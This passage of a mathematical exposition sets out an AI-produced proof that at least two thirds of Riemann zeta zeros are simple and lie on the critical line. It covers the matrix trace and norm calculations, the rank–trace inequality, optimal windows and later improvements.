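| 21.02 (second zero) | 0.19 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

ν is negative at some heights, so it is not a true density. The pole part matters only for small τ, since its absolute value is at most 3√X/(1 + |τ|). At height T = 10¹², with X = T/2π, this bound is about a millionth, while μ is about 4.1.

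Each entry of G involves two copies of a window of length L, so the formula applies with log X = L, which means X = T/2π, and

G_jk ≈ (1/c) ∫ φ̂(τ − α_j) φ̂(τ − α_k) ν(τ) dτ.

The two sides differ only by a remainder from zeros outside the chosen range of heights, and the window's smooth edges make this remainder negligible.

Claude's first version reports a numerical test of this identity for heights between 600 and 1200. In this range, X is 95.5, so the smooth terms and just 34 prime powers determine all the entries of a matrix with 436 rows. Claude also calculated the same entries from the first few thousand known zeros. The largest difference between the two matrices was about a hundred-millionth of the largest entry.

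### The trace

The sampling identity already gives the trace from the zeros, because each zero, on or off the critical line, adds 1 to it. The revised paper uses only this argument, while the first version also derives the trace from the primes.

For a diagonal entry, the integral contains φ̂(τ − α_k)², which is large only when τ is near α_k and whose integral over all τ is 2π ∫ φ(u)² du. After division by c, the smooth part contributes about (2π/L) · μ(α_k). Since 2π/L is also the spacing of the frequencies α_k, the sum of these contributions approximates the integral of μ from T to 2T, which equals N up to an error of at most a constant times log T.

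A prime power n contributes a multiple of cos(α_k log n) to the k-th diagonal entry. From one frequency to the next, the angle α_k log n increases by 2π · (log n)/L. For n below X, this increase is less than a full turn, so the cosines largely cancel when added over k. At T = 10¹², the sum for n = 2 has about four trillion terms but never exceeds 12 in absolute value. The cancellation is weaker for n close to X, but the window makes the contribution small for those n. All the prime powers together change the trace by at most a constant times √X, and so does the pole part. At T = 10¹², √X is about 400,000 and N is about 4.2 trillion.

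### The squared norm as a double integral

The squared norm is the sum of G_jk² over all j and k. Squaring the integral for G_jk gives a double integral over two heights, τ and τ′. The sampling identity then evaluates the sums over the frequencies. For the flat window, the result is

squared norm ≈ ∫∫ K(L(τ − τ′)) ν(τ) ν(τ′) dτ dτ′,

where K is the Fejér kernel and both variables run from T to 2T. This is Montgomery's sum over pairs of zeros, with the density ν in place of the zeros themselves. All the arguments of K are now real, wherever the zeros are.

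The sampling identity needs an infinite grid of frequencies, but the matrix uses only those between T and 2T. Correcting for this introduces the largest error in the calculation, at most a constant times N · log log T/log T. The revised paper's bounds on this error and on the product of P and Π are smaller than its own estimates support. The first version has the correct bounds, and the errors are negligible for large T with either set of bounds.

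Since ν has three parts, multiplying out ν(τ)ν(τ′) gives several kinds of product. The product of μ with itself is the simplest. On the whole range μ is close to L/2π, and the integral of K(Lx) over all x is 2π/L. So this product contributes about

T · (L/2π)² · (2π/L) = TL/2π,

which is N to leading order.

The products of μ with P nearly vanish, because μ hardly changes while the waves in P go through many cycles. The products with Π are small because Π itself is small. Together, all these products contribute at most a constant times N/log² T.

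This leaves P(τ)P(τ′), which has a term for each ordered pair of prime powers n and m.

### Where the third comes from

Take a pair with n = m first, and keep the difference x = τ − τ′ fixed. As τ′ runs from T to 2T, the product cos(τ log n) · cos(τ′ log n) averages ½ cos(x log n). Integrating this wave against the kernel uses the fact that the Fourier transform of the Fejér kernel is a triangle:

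∫ K(Lx) cos(x log n) dx = (2π/L) · (1 − (log n)/L).

Slow waves therefore keep almost their full weight, and the weight falls to zero as n approaches X. Including the coefficients of P, all the terms with n = m add up to

(T/πL²) · Σ (Λ(n)²/n) · (log X − log n), with n running up to X.

The value of this sum follows from the average density of the primes:

1. Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the sum of Λ(n)/n for n up to x is log x, with an error that stays bounded. If we put y = log n, the weights Λ(n)/n are therefore spread evenly in y, on average.
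2. In Λ(n)²/n there is another factor Λ(n), which is log n when n is prime. Higher prime powers change the sum only by a bounded amount. So the sum of Λ(n)²/n for n up to x is about the integral of y from 0 to log x, or ½ log² x.
3. The factor log X − log n is the length of the interval from log n to log X. Multiplying by it and summing over n is the same as integrating the sums from step 2, so the result is about the integral of ½y² from 0 to L, or L³/6.

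The terms with n = m contribute (T/πL²) · L³/6 = TL/6π, which is N/3 to leading order. Adding the N from the smooth part gives a squared norm of 4N/3.

P² is as large as μ² on average over the range, but the prime part contributes only a third as much to the squared norm because the kernel damps its faster waves. The same third appears in Montgomery's calculation as 2∫α(1 − α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1. Here α is (log n)/L. Since α(1 − α) is symmetric about 1/2, prime powers below √X contribute half of the N/3, and those between √X and X contribute the other half.

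The approximation L³/6 is good only for large X. For X = 10, the exact sum is 1.56, while L³/6 is 2.03. The first version calculates the matrix from known zeros at heights between 1000 and 2000, with a window that is flat over 90% of its length. It finds a squared norm of 1.387 times the trace instead of 1.333.

### Pairs of different prime powers

When n and m are different, the product of their terms contains two waves in τ′, one with frequency log n − log m and a faster one with frequency log n + log m. The integral of the faster wave from T to 2T is bounded, because its frequency is at least log 4. The slower wave is harder to deal with, because its integral can be as large as 2/|log n − log m|. For neighbouring numbers near X this is about 2X, or T/π, so a single such pair can contribute about as much as a pair with n = m.

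Adding up the absolute values of these terms gives too large a bound if the only fact used about Λ(n) is that it never exceeds log n. The bound is then larger than N by a factor of order log T. Claude's proof instead uses an inequality that Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan published in 1974. Take distinct real numbers λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_R, and let δ_r be the distance from λ_r to its nearest neighbour. For any complex numbers x_r and z_r,

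|Σ x_r z_s / (λ_r − λ_s)| ≤ (3π/2) · √(Σ |x_r|²/δ_r) · √(Σ |z_r|²/δ_r),

where the sum on the left is over all pairs with r ≠ s. The differences λ_r − λ_s and λ_s − λ_r have opposite signs, and the inequality takes advantage of the resulting cancellation. Montgomery and Vaughan proved it for the case where z_r is the complex conjugate of x_r, and the general case follows in a few lines.

Here the λ's are the logarithms of the prime powers up to X. The next prime power after n is at least n + 1, so its logarithm is larger by at least 1/(2n). The coefficients x_r and z_r are at most Λ(n)/√n in absolute value, apart from a factor of up to πL that comes from the kernel. In the sums on the right, the term for n is then at most

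(Λ(n)²/n) · 2n = 2Λ(n)².

A Chebyshev-type estimate bounds the sum of these terms by a constant times X log X. After division by L², the pairs with n ≠ m together contribute at most a constant times X. With X = T/2π, that is at most a constant times N/log T, negligible compared with N/3.

With the constants worked out, this bound is about 18/L times the contribution from n = m, so it shrinks very slowly relative to that contribution. It is smaller than the contribution only when T exceeds about 400 million, and at T = 10¹² it is still 70% as large. The actual terms seem to be much smaller than the bound. The first version reports tests at T = 2000 and T = 10,000, with a slightly different window and prime powers up to (T/2π)^0.9. In these tests, the smooth part and the terms with n = m alone predicted the squared norm to within 0.1%.

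### Why the primes stop near T

As X grows, the bound for n ≠ m grows in proportion to X, while the main terms are only of order T log T. The argument therefore works while X is at most about T, and fails once X is larger than T by more than a factor of order log T. (A larger constant multiple of T would not help, because only the ratio of log X to log T affects the limit.)

The waves show what goes wrong. For neighbouring numbers n and n + 1 just below X, the difference of the logarithms is about 1/X. Between T and 2T, their slow wave completes T/(2πX) cycles. With X = T/2π this is exactly one cycle, so the wave averages to zero. If X were a hundred times larger, it would complete only a hundredth of a cycle and hardly cancel at all. The same would be true of n and n + h for small h, so the double integral would depend on sums of the form

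Σ Λ(n)Λ(n + h), with n running up to X.

Such a sum essentially counts pairs of primes at distance h. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that it is asymptotic to X times a constant that depends on h. The constant should be about 1.32 for h = 2 and 2.64 for h = 6, so primes six apart should be about twice as common as primes two apart. For odd h the constant is 0, because one of the two numbers is even. These conjectures were unproven when Claude's paper appeared. According to the paper, Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture for α greater than 1 would supply equivalent information.

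Using fewer primes makes the squared norm larger. If X = (T/2π)^λ with λ below 1, the window is shorter and there are only about λN test functions. The trace is still about N, so the nonzero eigenvalues must average at least 1/λ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared norm is then at least about N/λ. Its actual value is (1/λ + λ/3)N, as in Montgomery's formula, which decreases as λ increases to 1.

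### Other windows

A general window has φ(u)² ≈ ψ(u/L), where ψ is a fixed, even, positive function on the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. The flat window has ψ = 1. The squared norm is (R(ψ) + o(1))N, where

R(ψ) = [ ∫ ψ(u)² du + ∫∫ |u − v| ψ(u) ψ(v) du dv ] / ( ∫ ψ(u) du )²

and all the integrals run from −1/2 to 1/2. The first term in the numerator comes from the smooth part of the density and the second from the primes. For the flat window the first term is 1. The second is the average distance between two random points in an interval of length 1, which is 1/3, so R = 4/3.

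By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the flat window gives the smallest possible smooth contribution. A window with more weight in the middle increases this contribution but reduces the one from the primes, since |u − v| is then smaller on average. For the cosine-shaped window, the smooth contribution is 1.0061 and the prime contribution is 0.3214, compared with 1 and 0.3333 for the flat window. The total falls from 1.3333 to 1.3275.

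Lamzouri gets the same constants without the matrix by citing the unconditional version of Montgomery's theorem. For a suitable function f, that theorem gives a sum over pairs of zeros as N times (f(0) + 2∫₀¹ αf(α) dα). The sum contains an extra weight, 4/(4 − (ρ − ρ′)²), which Lamzouri can't use in his argument. He removes it exactly by applying the theorem to two functions, the second with a coefficient of order 1/log² T, and subtracting the results.

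### What the calculation uses

Apart from linear algebra, Claude's proof relies on five standard tools:

- Weil's explicit formula
- the Riemann–von Mangoldt formula for N, and the fact that heights between t and t + 1 contain at most a constant times log t zeros
- Stirling's formula for the gamma function, which gives the size of μ
- the estimates of Chebyshev and Mertens for sums over primes
- the inequality of Montgomery and Vaughan

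The proof uses estimates for primes that are weaker than the prime number theorem, which gives the density of primes near x as about 1/log x. It needs no zero-density estimate, zero-free region or mollifier.

Aryan had already evaluated Montgomery's sum without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and so had Baluyot and colleagues. In 2025, Baluyot's group corrected their original proof and extended the theorem to heights between T and 2T. Claude's paper repeats the calculation in full because its proof requires error bounds for a particular finite set of test functions.

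The calculation also works for a Dirichlet L-function with a fixed primitive character χ, with Λ(n)χ(n) replacing Λ(n) in the prime part. In the terms with n = m, χ appears only through |χ(n)|², which is 0 if n shares a factor with the modulus q and 1 otherwise. The only terms lost are those at powers of the finitely many primes dividing q, which don't affect the limit. The Montgomery–Vaughan inequality bounds the terms with n ≠ m using only the absolute values of the coefficients, which are no larger than before. The squared norm is again R(ψ) times the number of zeros, which is why Theorem B has the same constants as Theorem A.

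## From the matrix to two thirds

For the flat window, the trace of G is N and its squared norm is 4N/3, up to errors negligible compared with N. The last step of Claude's proof derives a count of zeros from these two numbers, using one inequality about symmetric matrices that involves no number theory. Below, tr A is the trace of a matrix A and ‖A‖² is its squared norm.

### The rank–trace inequality

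Let P and Q be symmetric matrices of the same size. If P has no negative eigenvalues and Q has at most b positive ones, then

rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖².

The squared norm on the right is that of the sum P + Q. This makes the inequality usable, because the primes give the squared norm of G as a whole but not those of the parts that come from different kinds of zeros.

P and Q can cancel. If Q = −P, their sum is zero, so its squared norm gives no information about P. The coefficients 2 and 4 account for this cancellation. An eigenvalue 1 of P adds 2 to the right-hand side, but an eigenvalue −1 of Q that cancels it subtracts 4.

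Claude's revised paper proves the inequality in four steps:

1. Split Q into Q₊ − Q₋, where Q₊ contains the positive eigenvalues and Q₋ the absolute values of the negative ones. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, and their product is zero. Expanding the square gives ‖P + Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q₊‖² + ‖Q₋‖² + 2 tr(PQ₊) − 2 tr(PQ₋). The trace of a product of two matrices without negative eigenvalues is never negative, so leaving out 2 tr(PQ₊) can only make the right-hand side smaller.
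2. List the eigenvalues of P as p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … and those of Q₋ as n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ …. John von Neumann's trace inequality states that tr(PQ₋) is at most p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …. Hence ‖P‖² − 2 tr(PQ₋) + ‖Q₋‖² is at least the sum of all the squares (pᵢ − nᵢ)².
3. Let r be the rank of P. For the first r of these squares, use x² ≥ 2x − 1, which is (x − 1)² ≥ 0 rearranged. Each is at least 2pᵢ − 2nᵢ − 1, and so at least 2pᵢ − 4nᵢ − 1. In the remaining squares pᵢ is 0, and nᵢ² is certainly at least −4nᵢ. Together they come to at least 2 tr P − r − 4 tr Q₋.
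4. For each positive eigenvalue of Q, use x² ≥ 4x − 4, which is (x − 2)² ≥ 0 rearranged. There are at most b of them, so ‖Q₊‖² is at least 4 tr Q₊ − 4b.

Adding the results of steps 3 and 4 gives the inequality ‖P + Q‖² ≥ 2 tr P − r + 4 tr Q − 4b.

Von Neumann's inequality gives the worst possible cancellation between P and Q₋. Suppose P has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and Q₋ has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Depending on the angle between their eigenvectors, tr(PQ₋) ranges from 2 to 6, and ‖P − Q₋‖² correspondingly falls from 10 to 2. The minimum, 2 = (3 − 2)² + (1 − 0)², occurs when the eigenvectors for the largest eigenvalues line up. The proof can therefore assume this worst case without knowing the actual eigenvectors.

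Anthropic's informal note, *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, reaches the same conclusion by rotating Q. A rotation changes neither the trace of Q nor its number of positive eigenvalues, so ‖P + Q‖² is the only term in the inequality that changes. Some rotation minimizes this term, and at that minimum P and Q commute. One can then diagonalize both matrices at once, and the inequality reduces to x² ≥ 0, (x − 1)² ≥ 0 and (x − 2)² ≥ 0 for individual diagonal entries.

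### Two thirds are simple and on the line

To apply the inequality, sort the zeros in the chosen range of heights. Let s₁ be the number of simple zeros on the critical line, s₂ the number of multiple zeros on the line (each counted once) and p the number of distinct off-line pairs. A multiple zero on the line accounts for at least two of the N zeros, and so does an off-line pair. Therefore

s₁ + 2s₂ + 2p ≤ N,

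apart from the zeros in the narrow margins at both ends of the range.

Now divide G differently from before. Let P₁ be the sum of the pieces from the simple zeros on the line, and let Q₁ be everything else, including the multiple zeros on the line. Each simple zero adds a matrix of rank one and trace at most 1, so the rank and the trace of P₁ are both at most s₁. A multiple zero adds one positive direction to Q₁, and an off-line pair adds at most one. By the same inertia argument as before, Q₁ has at most s₂ + p positive eigenvalues. The rank–trace inequality with b = s₂ + p gives

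s₁ ≥ rank P₁ ≥ 2 tr P₁ + 4 tr Q₁ − 4(s₂ + p) − ‖G‖².

Since tr Q₁ = tr G − tr P₁, the right-hand side equals

4 tr G − 2(tr P₁ + 2s₂ + 2p) − ‖G‖².

The bracket is at most s₁ + 2s₂ + 2p, and hence at most N. So

s₁ ≥ 4 tr G − 2N − ‖G‖² = 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3,

up to an error of o(N). This is part (i) of Theorem A. The margins and the trace contribute errors of order √T times a power of log T, and the largest error comes from the squared norm.

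The chain uses the trace of G only as a whole, so the proof never needs the trace of an individual pair. This is convenient because the finite grid of frequencies cuts off part of each zero's vector. As Claude notes in the first version, an off-line pair far from the line but near one end of the range may then have a trace very different from 2m.

Putting all the zeros on the line into P, including the multiple ones, would also give 2N/3. But the rank of P would then count distinct zeros on the line, so the result would not show how many are simple.

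It is instructive to set the chain beside Montgomery's. Under the Riemann hypothesis, he had

2N − Nˢ ≤ Σ m² ≤ 4N/3,

where the second inequality depended on leaving out the pairs of zeros at different heights. Claude's chain amounts to

2N − s₁ ≤ ‖G‖² = 4N/3.

The squared norm of the whole matrix now stands where Σ m² did, and nothing has to be left out.

The first version also proves the rank–trace inequality with a free parameter c > 0:

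‖P + Q‖² ≥ c tr P − (c²/4) rank P + 2c tr Q − c²b.

The case c = 2 is the inequality above. Repeating the chain with any c between 0 and 4 gives a share of at least 2 − (4/3)/(c − c²/4). This bound is largest at c = 2 and falls to 22% at c = 1 or c = 3. The best value is 2 because of how the proof scales the matrix. An isolated simple zero has eigenvalue 1 and an isolated double zero has eigenvalue 2, which are the values where x² ≥ 2x − 1 and x² ≥ 4x − 4, respectively, become equalities.

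### Five sixths are distinct

Part (ii) of Theorem A follows from the same chain, stopped one step earlier. Using only that tr P₁ is at most s₁, we get

3s₁ + 4(s₂ + p) ≥ 4 tr G − ‖G‖² = 8N/3.

Subtracting s₁ + 2s₂ + 2p ≤ N leaves 2(s₁ + s₂ + p) ≥ 5N/3, so

s₁ + s₂ + p ≥ 5N/6.

The number of distinct zeros is s₁ + s₂ + 2p, which is at least s₁ + s₂ + p. The smaller sum is the number of distinct zeros with real part at least 1/2, since each off-line pair has one member to the right of the line. The lower bound of 5N/6 distinct zeros therefore holds even without counting those to the left of the line.

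The coefficients 3 and 4 are values of the function 4λ − λ², whose sum over the eigenvalues λ of G is 4 tr G − ‖G‖². The function equals 3 at λ = 1, reaches its maximum of 4 at λ = 2, and is negative for every negative λ. By the inequality above, each simple zero on the line accounts for at most 3 units of the sum, and each multiple zero or off-line pair for at most 4.

Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek had obtained 5/6 from the inequality m² ≥ 3m − 2, but one cannot simply replace m by an eigenvalue. According to Anthropic's account of the search, the coordinating model instance considered this and noted that the replacement would give 5/6 if no eigenvalue were below 1 or strictly between 1 and 2, but that overlaps between neighbouring zeros make this condition fail.

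The choice of P₁ avoids the problem. For example, two simple zeros on the line half a grid step apart have eigenvalues 1.64 and 0.36. Together they contribute 8 − 2.81 = 5.19 to the sum of 4λ − λ², which is within their allowance of 6. The proof uses only the rank and trace of P₁, so these eigenvalues don't need to be whole numbers.

The computer-checked proof takes a slightly different route to 5/6, which the first version describes. It uses a refined inequality with c = 3 that distinguishes double zeros from those of higher multiplicity. This gives 2N_d ≥ 6 tr G − ‖G‖² − 3N, whose right-hand side is again 5N/3.

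### Six zeros

We can compare the bound with the true count in a small example with six zeros, counted with multiplicity, and a flat window. The zeros are far from the ends of the range, and the vectors of different zeros or pairs are perpendicular unless stated otherwise. The trace is 6 in every case, so the bound for simple zeros on the line is 4·6 − 2·6 − ‖G‖² = 12 − ‖G‖². As before, y is the distance of a pair from the line and L is the length of the window.

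| Six zeros | Squared norm | Bound | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| four simple zeros and one double zero, all on the line | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| three pairs almost on the line | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| four simple zeros on the line and one pair at yL = 1 | 8.76 | 3.24 | 4 |
| six simple zeros on the line, in three couples half a grid step apart | 8.43 | 3.57 | 6 |
| four simple zeros on the line and one pair at yL = 3 | 28.3 | −16.3 | 4 |

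In the first row the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the bound is exact. The ratio of squared norm to trace is 8/6 = 4/3, the same as for the matrix built from the actual zeros. In the second row each pair has eigenvalues close to 2 and 0, like a double zero, and the bound is exact again.

The pair at yL = 1 has eigenvalues 2.18 and −0.18. Their squares add up to 4.76 instead of 4, which lowers the bound to 3.24. In the fourth row, all six zeros are simple and on the line, but their overlaps raise the squared norm, so the bound is little more than half of six.

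A single pair at yL = 3 makes the bound useless for a set this small. For the actual zeros, the primes fix the squared norm at 4N/3, which limits how many such pairs there can be. Each pair has a squared norm of 24.3, so if they didn't overlap with any other zeros, at most about 3% of all zeros could belong to them. Pairs very close to the line are the hardest to exclude because they add the least to the squared norm. Pairs far from the line can reduce one another's effect by clustering, as in Montgomery's sum, but the rank–trace inequality holds for clusters too.

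Assigning each zero its own contribution to the squared norm would not have worked. Anthropic's account describes experiments in which a Claude instance looked for the smallest possible squared norm of a matrix built from a given number of simple zeros on the line and off-line pairs. The vectors could overlap in any way, provided that each zero added 1 to the trace. In all thirteen cases the instance tried, the minimum was 1 for each zero on the line plus 4 for each pair, which gives 8 for four zeros on the line and one pair.

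The instance then looked for a general lower bound on ‖G‖² in which each zero or pair contributed a term based on the square of its own trace. Several candidates failed once it allowed the traces to vary. For example, a pair with almost no trace would add almost nothing to the bound but could still cancel parts of the matrix that came from other zeros. The rank–trace inequality uses terms proportional to the traces instead of their squares, and it proves the minimum that the experiments had found. With n simple zeros on the line and k pairs, it becomes n ≥ 2n + 8k − 4k − ‖G‖², which simplifies to ‖G‖² ≥ n + 4k.

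### Why Cauchy–Schwarz gives only one half

There is a plainer way to count zeros with the same two numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a symmetric matrix with positive trace has at least (tr G)²/‖G‖² positive eigenvalues. For G this is N²/(4N/3), or 3N/4. By the inertia argument G has at most s₁ + s₂ + p positive eigenvalues, so

s₁ + s₂ + p ≥ 3N/4.

Doubling this and subtracting s₁ + 2s₂ + 2p ≤ N gives s₁ ≥ N/2. An off-line pair contributes two zeros but only one positive eigenvalue, which is why 3/4 becomes 2 · 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. The rank–trace inequality replaces 3/4 with 5/6, and the same subtraction gives 2 · 5/6 − 1 = 2/3.

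The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is an equality only when all the positive eigenvalues are equal and there are no negative ones. Here that would mean 3N/4 positive eigenvalues, each equal to 4/3. But suppose only half of the zeros were simple and on the line, and the other half formed N/4 off-line pairs. By the minimum just derived, the squared norm would be at least N/2 + 4 · N/4 = 3N/2, which is more than 4N/3. This arrangement is therefore impossible, even though Cauchy–Schwarz allows it.

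The same loss occurs under the Riemann hypothesis. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the multiplicities shows that at least three quarters of the zeros are distinct, but using the fact that multiplicities are whole numbers raises this bound to five sixths.

If R is the ratio of squared norm to trace, the rank–trace bound is 2 − R and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 2/R − 1, both as shares of N. For R between 1 and 2, the rank–trace bound is larger by (R − 1)(2 − R)/R. For R above 2, both bounds are negative, so Cauchy–Schwarz never gives a better useful bound. In the first three rows of the table, Cauchy–Schwarz gives lower bounds of 3, 0 and 2.2 simple zeros on the line. For the actual zeros between heights 1000 and 2000, Claude's first version gives guaranteed shares of 38% and 40%, compared with 49% and 51% from the rank–trace inequality with the same windows.

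### The best window

For a general window, the squared norm is R(ψ)N, and the two bounds become

s₁ ≥ (2 − R(ψ))N and N_d ≥ ((3 − R(ψ))/2)N.

Every reduction in R(ψ) therefore increases the proven share of simple zeros on the line by the same amount. R(ψ) is a fraction with numerator

∫ ψ(u)² du + ∫∫ |u − v| ψ(u) ψ(v) du dv

and denominator (∫ψ)², all integrals running from −1/2 to 1/2. Multiplying ψ by a constant leaves the fraction unchanged, so we can hold ∫ψ fixed and minimise the numerator.

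Add a small change η to ψ, with ∫η = 0. The part of the numerator's change that is proportional to η is

2 ∫ η(u) [ψ(u) + ∫ |u − v| ψ(v) dv] du.

At a minimum this must vanish for every such η, which is possible only if the expression in square brackets is constant. Now differentiate it twice with respect to u. The slope of |u − v| jumps from −1 to 1 at u = v, so the second derivative of the inner integral is 2ψ(u). The condition becomes

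ψ″ + 2ψ = 0,

and its even solutions are the multiples of ψ(u) = cos(√2 u). This cosine arch is 1 in the middle of the interval and about 0.76 at either end.

It gives a minimum because the rest of the change, ∫η² + ∫∫ |u − v| η(u) η(v) du dv, is positive for every nonzero η. If H(u) is the integral of η from −1/2 to u, the double integral equals −2∫H². H is zero at both ends of the interval, so ∫H² is at most ∫η²/π². The rest of the change is therefore at least (1 − 2/π²)∫η².

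The value of R follows without calculating the double integral. If the expression in square brackets has the constant value C, the numerator is C∫ψ, and R is C/∫ψ. Evaluating it at u = 0 gives

C = cos(1/√2) + (1/√2) sin(1/√2) ≈ 1.2196,

while ∫ψ = √2 sin(1/√2) ≈ 0.9187. Hence

R = 1/2 + (1/√2) cot(1/√2) ≈ 1.3275.

The share of simple zeros on the line is at least 2 − 1.3275, or 67.25%, and the share of distinct zeros is at least 83.62%.

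These are Montgomery and Taylor's constants, because the same minimisation problem arises in their argument under the Riemann hypothesis. The gain over the flat window is less than 0.6 percentage points, and the exact shape hardly matters near the optimum. The parabola 1 − u², for instance, gives R ≈ 1.32751, compared with 1.32750 for the cosine. But a triangle that falls to zero at both ends gives R ≈ 1.567 and a bound of only 43%. The best window improves the Cauchy–Schwarz method's bound only from 50% to 50.66%.

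### What was new

All the constants in Theorem A are older than the theorem. Steps 3 and 4 of the proof use versions of inequalities that Montgomery and others had applied to the multiplicities of zeros, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot and colleagues, had already evaluated the sum over pairs of zeros without the hypothesis, and Goldston and Suriajaya had worked out what would follow if the rest of the argument could also do without it. The linear algebra is classical too, except for the rank–trace inequality.

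Anthropic's announcement describes the result as a combination of the work of Aryan and of Baluyot and colleagues with Bombieri's. That is a fair account of its origins, but it leaves out how much the last step adds. Claude's proof uses an upper limit on the number of positive eigenvalues that off-line pairs can produce, rather than Bombieri's theorem on negative eigenvalues. An inequality then combines this limit with the rank, the trace and the squared norm, and Claude's paper cites no precedent for that combination.

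The new part is short and requires no new estimate for primes or for the zeta function. Goldston and Suriajaya's theorem required a bound on the number of pairs of zeros at equal height, and the need for that bound had stopped the earlier authors. Claude's proof avoids it by going directly from the whole sum to the number of simple zeros on the line.

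## How far the method can go

Some arrangements of zeros have exactly the trace and squared norm that Claude's proof uses, but only two thirds of their zeros are simple and on the line. In one example, N marks are spaced one average gap apart on the critical line, so zeros at different marks have no overlap under the flat window. Two thirds of the marks have a simple zero, one sixth have a double zero, and one sixth are empty. The trace is 2N/3 + 2 · N/6 = N, and the squared norm is 2N/3 + 4 · N/6 = 4N/3.

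All of these zeros are on the line, but a third of them belong to double zeros. Splitting each double zero into an off-line pair very close to the line leaves the trace and squared norm almost unchanged, but puts a third of the zeros off the line. Claude writes in the revised paper that "nothing in the method distinguishes between 'two thirds' and 'all'".

The cosine-shaped window rules out both arrangements. With that window, the primes give a squared norm of 1.3275N, but the zeros in either arrangement would contribute at least 1.3333N even without overlaps. So each window adds its own condition, and a better argument might combine many of them.

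### The ceiling at 68.2%

Together, the conditions from all windows amount to knowing Montgomery's function F(α) for α between −1 and 1. Claude's revised paper considers arguments that use only this information and the division of the zeros into points on the line and off-line pairs, and that hold for each arrangement of zeros separately. No such argument can prove a share above about 0.682.

The limit comes from an explicit random arrangement of zeros that repeats after 256 average gaps. Eric Easley, who ran the Lean formalisation, established the limit, and Stephen McAleer sharpened it. On average, at most 68.183% of the zeros in this arrangement are simple and on the line. Its F(α) agrees with that of the zeta function to about forty decimal places at α = 1/256, 2/256 and so on up to 255/256. A valid argument that relies only on these data cannot prove a higher percentage for the zeta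 function, because it would also apply to the arrangement, where the higher percentage is false. The two functions may differ slightly between the 255 points, but correcting for this still keeps the limit below 68.19% for both the flat and the cosine-shaped window.

Lean checks only part of this result. A separate program calculates F for the arrangement in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, takes these ranges as given. It verifies the agreement at the 255 points and the inequality behind the correction. The averaging step is a single line in the paper's text. Theorems A and B don't depend on any of this.

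### Using the overlaps between zeros

The figure of 67.25% is almost one percentage point below the ceiling. Better windows cannot narrow this gap, but several papers have since narrowed it by using better inequalities.

They start from Lamzouri's proof, which drops the grid of frequencies and the matrix. Lamzouri shows that in any finite collection of complex numbers that is symmetric under conjugation, the number of simple real members is at least twice the size of the collection minus the sum of K² over all pairs, for a large class of kernels K. He represents each member by a function on an interval and chooses perpendicular directions in three stages:

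1. The first directions come from the multiple real members and the conjugate pairs. Here he uses (x − 2)² ≥ 0.
2. The next are those that the simple real members add. Here he uses (x − 1)² ≥ 0.
3. In the remaining directions the coefficients are never positive, so he needs no further inequality.

The second step loses nothing only if x = 1 in every direction, which would require simple zeros that don't overlap. *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Wang, 2026) keeps the term this step throws away. With the cosine-shaped window, three zeros close together always overlap, and Wang found a minimum for that overlap. This raises the bound by only 0.000007 percentage points, but it was the first improvement on 67.25%.

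Knausgård (2026), in *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, gained much more by choosing windows that make the overlaps large. On average there is one zero per gap, so most zeros have neighbours within a few gaps. Whatever these neighbours add to the squared norm is no longer available for multiple zeros. Knausgård proved inequalities for seven or eight consecutive zeros with computer assistance. For distinct zeros, his window gives 83.36% without the overlaps, less than the cosine window's 83.62%, and 83.90% with them. Lean checks the proofs except for the runs of three search programs.

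| | Simple and on the line | Distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Lamzouri | 67.25% | 83.62% |
| Knausgård | 67.35% | 83.90% |
| Knausgård's ceiling for sufficiently regular windows | 68.185% | 84.093% |

Knausgård's ceilings use the construction from Claude's paper, but with an arrangement he computed and certified himself. He also lists more than a dozen other reports, with values between 67.300% and 67.349% for simple zeros on the line.

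Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, used a different approach to obtain the original 67.25%, combining work of Bombieri's with a paper by M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Both works are about 25 years old, and Ye asks whether someone could have combined them to get this result 26 years before Claude.

### Primes beyond T

To pass the ceiling, one would have to know F(α) for α above 1, which means using primes beyond T. Claude's first version estimates how far this knowledge would have to reach for larger shares. A simple calculation comes close to its figures. Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture corresponds to F(α) = 1 for α above 1. With a flat window and prime powers up to T^λ, where λ is at least 1, the squared norm would then be (1 + 1/(3λ²))N, and the proven share would be

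1 − 1/(3λ²).

| Share | λ for the flat window | λ in Claude's first version | Primes up to, at T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.04 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 80% | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 1.83 | 1.70 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |

The last column uses the estimates from the first version. Even reaching 70% would take only about three times as many primes as the current proof can handle at this height, but with those extra primes the proof would depend on unproven statistics of prime pairs.

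Averaging over many Dirichlet L-functions partly avoids this obstacle. Claude's third version replaces the Montgomery–Vaughan inequality with a large-sieve inequality, which treats all the characters together. This raises λ to 3/2 and gives the average of 81.1% for simple zeros on the line.

### Higher moments

The k-th moment of a matrix is the average of the k-th powers of its eigenvalues. Claude's proof uses the first two moments, and knowing higher moments would restrict the eigenvalues further. But calculating the k-th moment from primes involves products of k prime powers, and the calculation works only while Xᵏ stays below about T². At X = T/2π, it barely covers the second moment.

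Without further hypotheses, higher moments do not improve the result. The third moment would require X to be below T^(2/3), so the matrix would have fewer than 2N/3 rows. Its rank cannot exceed the number of rows, so it could not certify more than two thirds of the zeros. The fourth moment would require X to be below √T, which leaves fewer than N/2 rows.

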